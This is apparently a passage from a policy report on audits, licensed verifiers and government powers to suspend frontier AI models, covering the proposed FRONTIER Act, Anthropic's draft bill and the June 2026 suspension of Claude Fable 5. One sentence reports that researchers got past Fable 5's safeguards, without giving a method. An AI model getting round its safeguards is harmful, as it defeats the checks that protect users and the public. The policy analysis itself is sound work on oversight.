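The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, goes furthest towards a real verdict. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and have revenues above $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and revenues above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed verifier. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the audit certifies compliance with a framework, while the verifier judges whether the company's safety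 practices are adequate.

The bill defines "acceptable" protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators apply a similar test, but they are government bodies and weigh one use at a time. A private verifier would have to weigh everything a model might do for or to the public. Two verifiers could agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still reach opposite opinions because one tolerates more risk. Both could hold a licence, and the developer would choose which one to hire. The government would have to approve each verifier's methods, which might narrow these differences, but the bill itself doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk of catastrophe.

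A verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. It would also sign an opinion on whether the developer's response to its recommendations was adequate. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had spotted the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. The bill lists no such penalty for being too strict. This difference should make verifiers cautious, but wanting to be hired again would encourage leniency, and it is hard to say which incentive would be stronger.

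The bill has not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released the outline of a revision that would leave stronger state laws in force, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later.

### Power to block a release

An adverse opinion from a verifier would not by itself take a model off the market. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

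The Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk were present or impending and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the danger were serious but not imminent, a verifier could therefore find that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, but the Secretary would have no grounds for an emergency order.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with similar limits but a different decision-maker. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other official could suspend one. thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that this sets an enormously high bar. Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in reply, and noted that in June he had publicly argued for a government power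 to block releases when few others would.

The American government has already blocked a model without any such law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered that other available models could do the same things. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and coordinate with the government on future models. The public never saw the criteria for the suspension, so outsiders could not tell whether the risk had fallen or the two sides had simply reached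 a deal.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that officials could use such open-ended power against a company whose model they consider "too woke". Both object to the lack of a standard and procedure, which a statute could supply.

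The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the federal testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The rule would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

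| Scheme | What it certifies | Who pays | Can it say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU self-assessment | Mostly a process: the provider's quality system and documents | The provider | Only the provider can, until authorities step in |
| EU notified body | Compliance with the Act's requirements | The provider | Yes, before sale |
| Graded frontier audits (proposed) | A process, and the truth of the developer's claims | Not settled | Only by reporting |
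| California's SB 813 | The auditor's competence | The assessed company may pay the auditor | The state can reject an auditor, not a model |
| FRONTIER Act audit (proposed) | A process: compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer | Only by reporting |
| FRONTIER Act verifier (proposed) | An outcome: whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer retains the verifier | By adverse opinion or referral |
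| FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed) | Nothing: it finds danger, never safety | The government | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time |

None of these schemes certifies a test result alone, though test scores would be part of the evidence.

### Is a weak verdict better than none?

People who want outside verdicts now can point out that the alternative is a verdict from the developer, who has the most to gain from a favourable one. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asks the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory, because companies decide how open to be when openness is voluntary. Waiting for better science also has a drawback. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, says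 that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. Aviation provides some support for acting now, since regulators approved flight software for decades without a way to measure its failure rate.

A poor certificate can do more harm than admitting ignorance. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system, and the company hid the silicone when inspectors came. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women had the implants. The AI Act also relies on notified bodies, and the companies they assess pay them, as Poly Implant Prothèse paid TÜV Rheinland. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

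How much false confidence matters depends on how people respond to a certificate. Suppose again that 20 of 100 models pose an unacceptable risk, and that a certifier stops 12 of them. If people use the remaining models as before, the harm falls by 60 per cent. But if hospitals and banks give models more dangerous work because they are certified, each of the 8 bad models still in use will do more damage. If each does more than two and a half times as much, the total harm will be higher than without certificates. If the certifier stopped only 4 of the 20, a rise of just a quarter in the damage from each of the other 16 would cancel the benefit.

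The case for an imperfect verdict is therefore strongest when the certifier catches a large share of bad models and can keep them off the market. It is weakest when a company pays for a favourable report on its own paperwork and the certifier has no power to act on what it finds. Careful wording would help such a report. "This company followed its published framework from January to June" is a narrow claim that is hard to mistake for "safe". A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could not limit itself to such a claim, because the bill requires it to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe. No auditing standard yet explains how to make that judgment.
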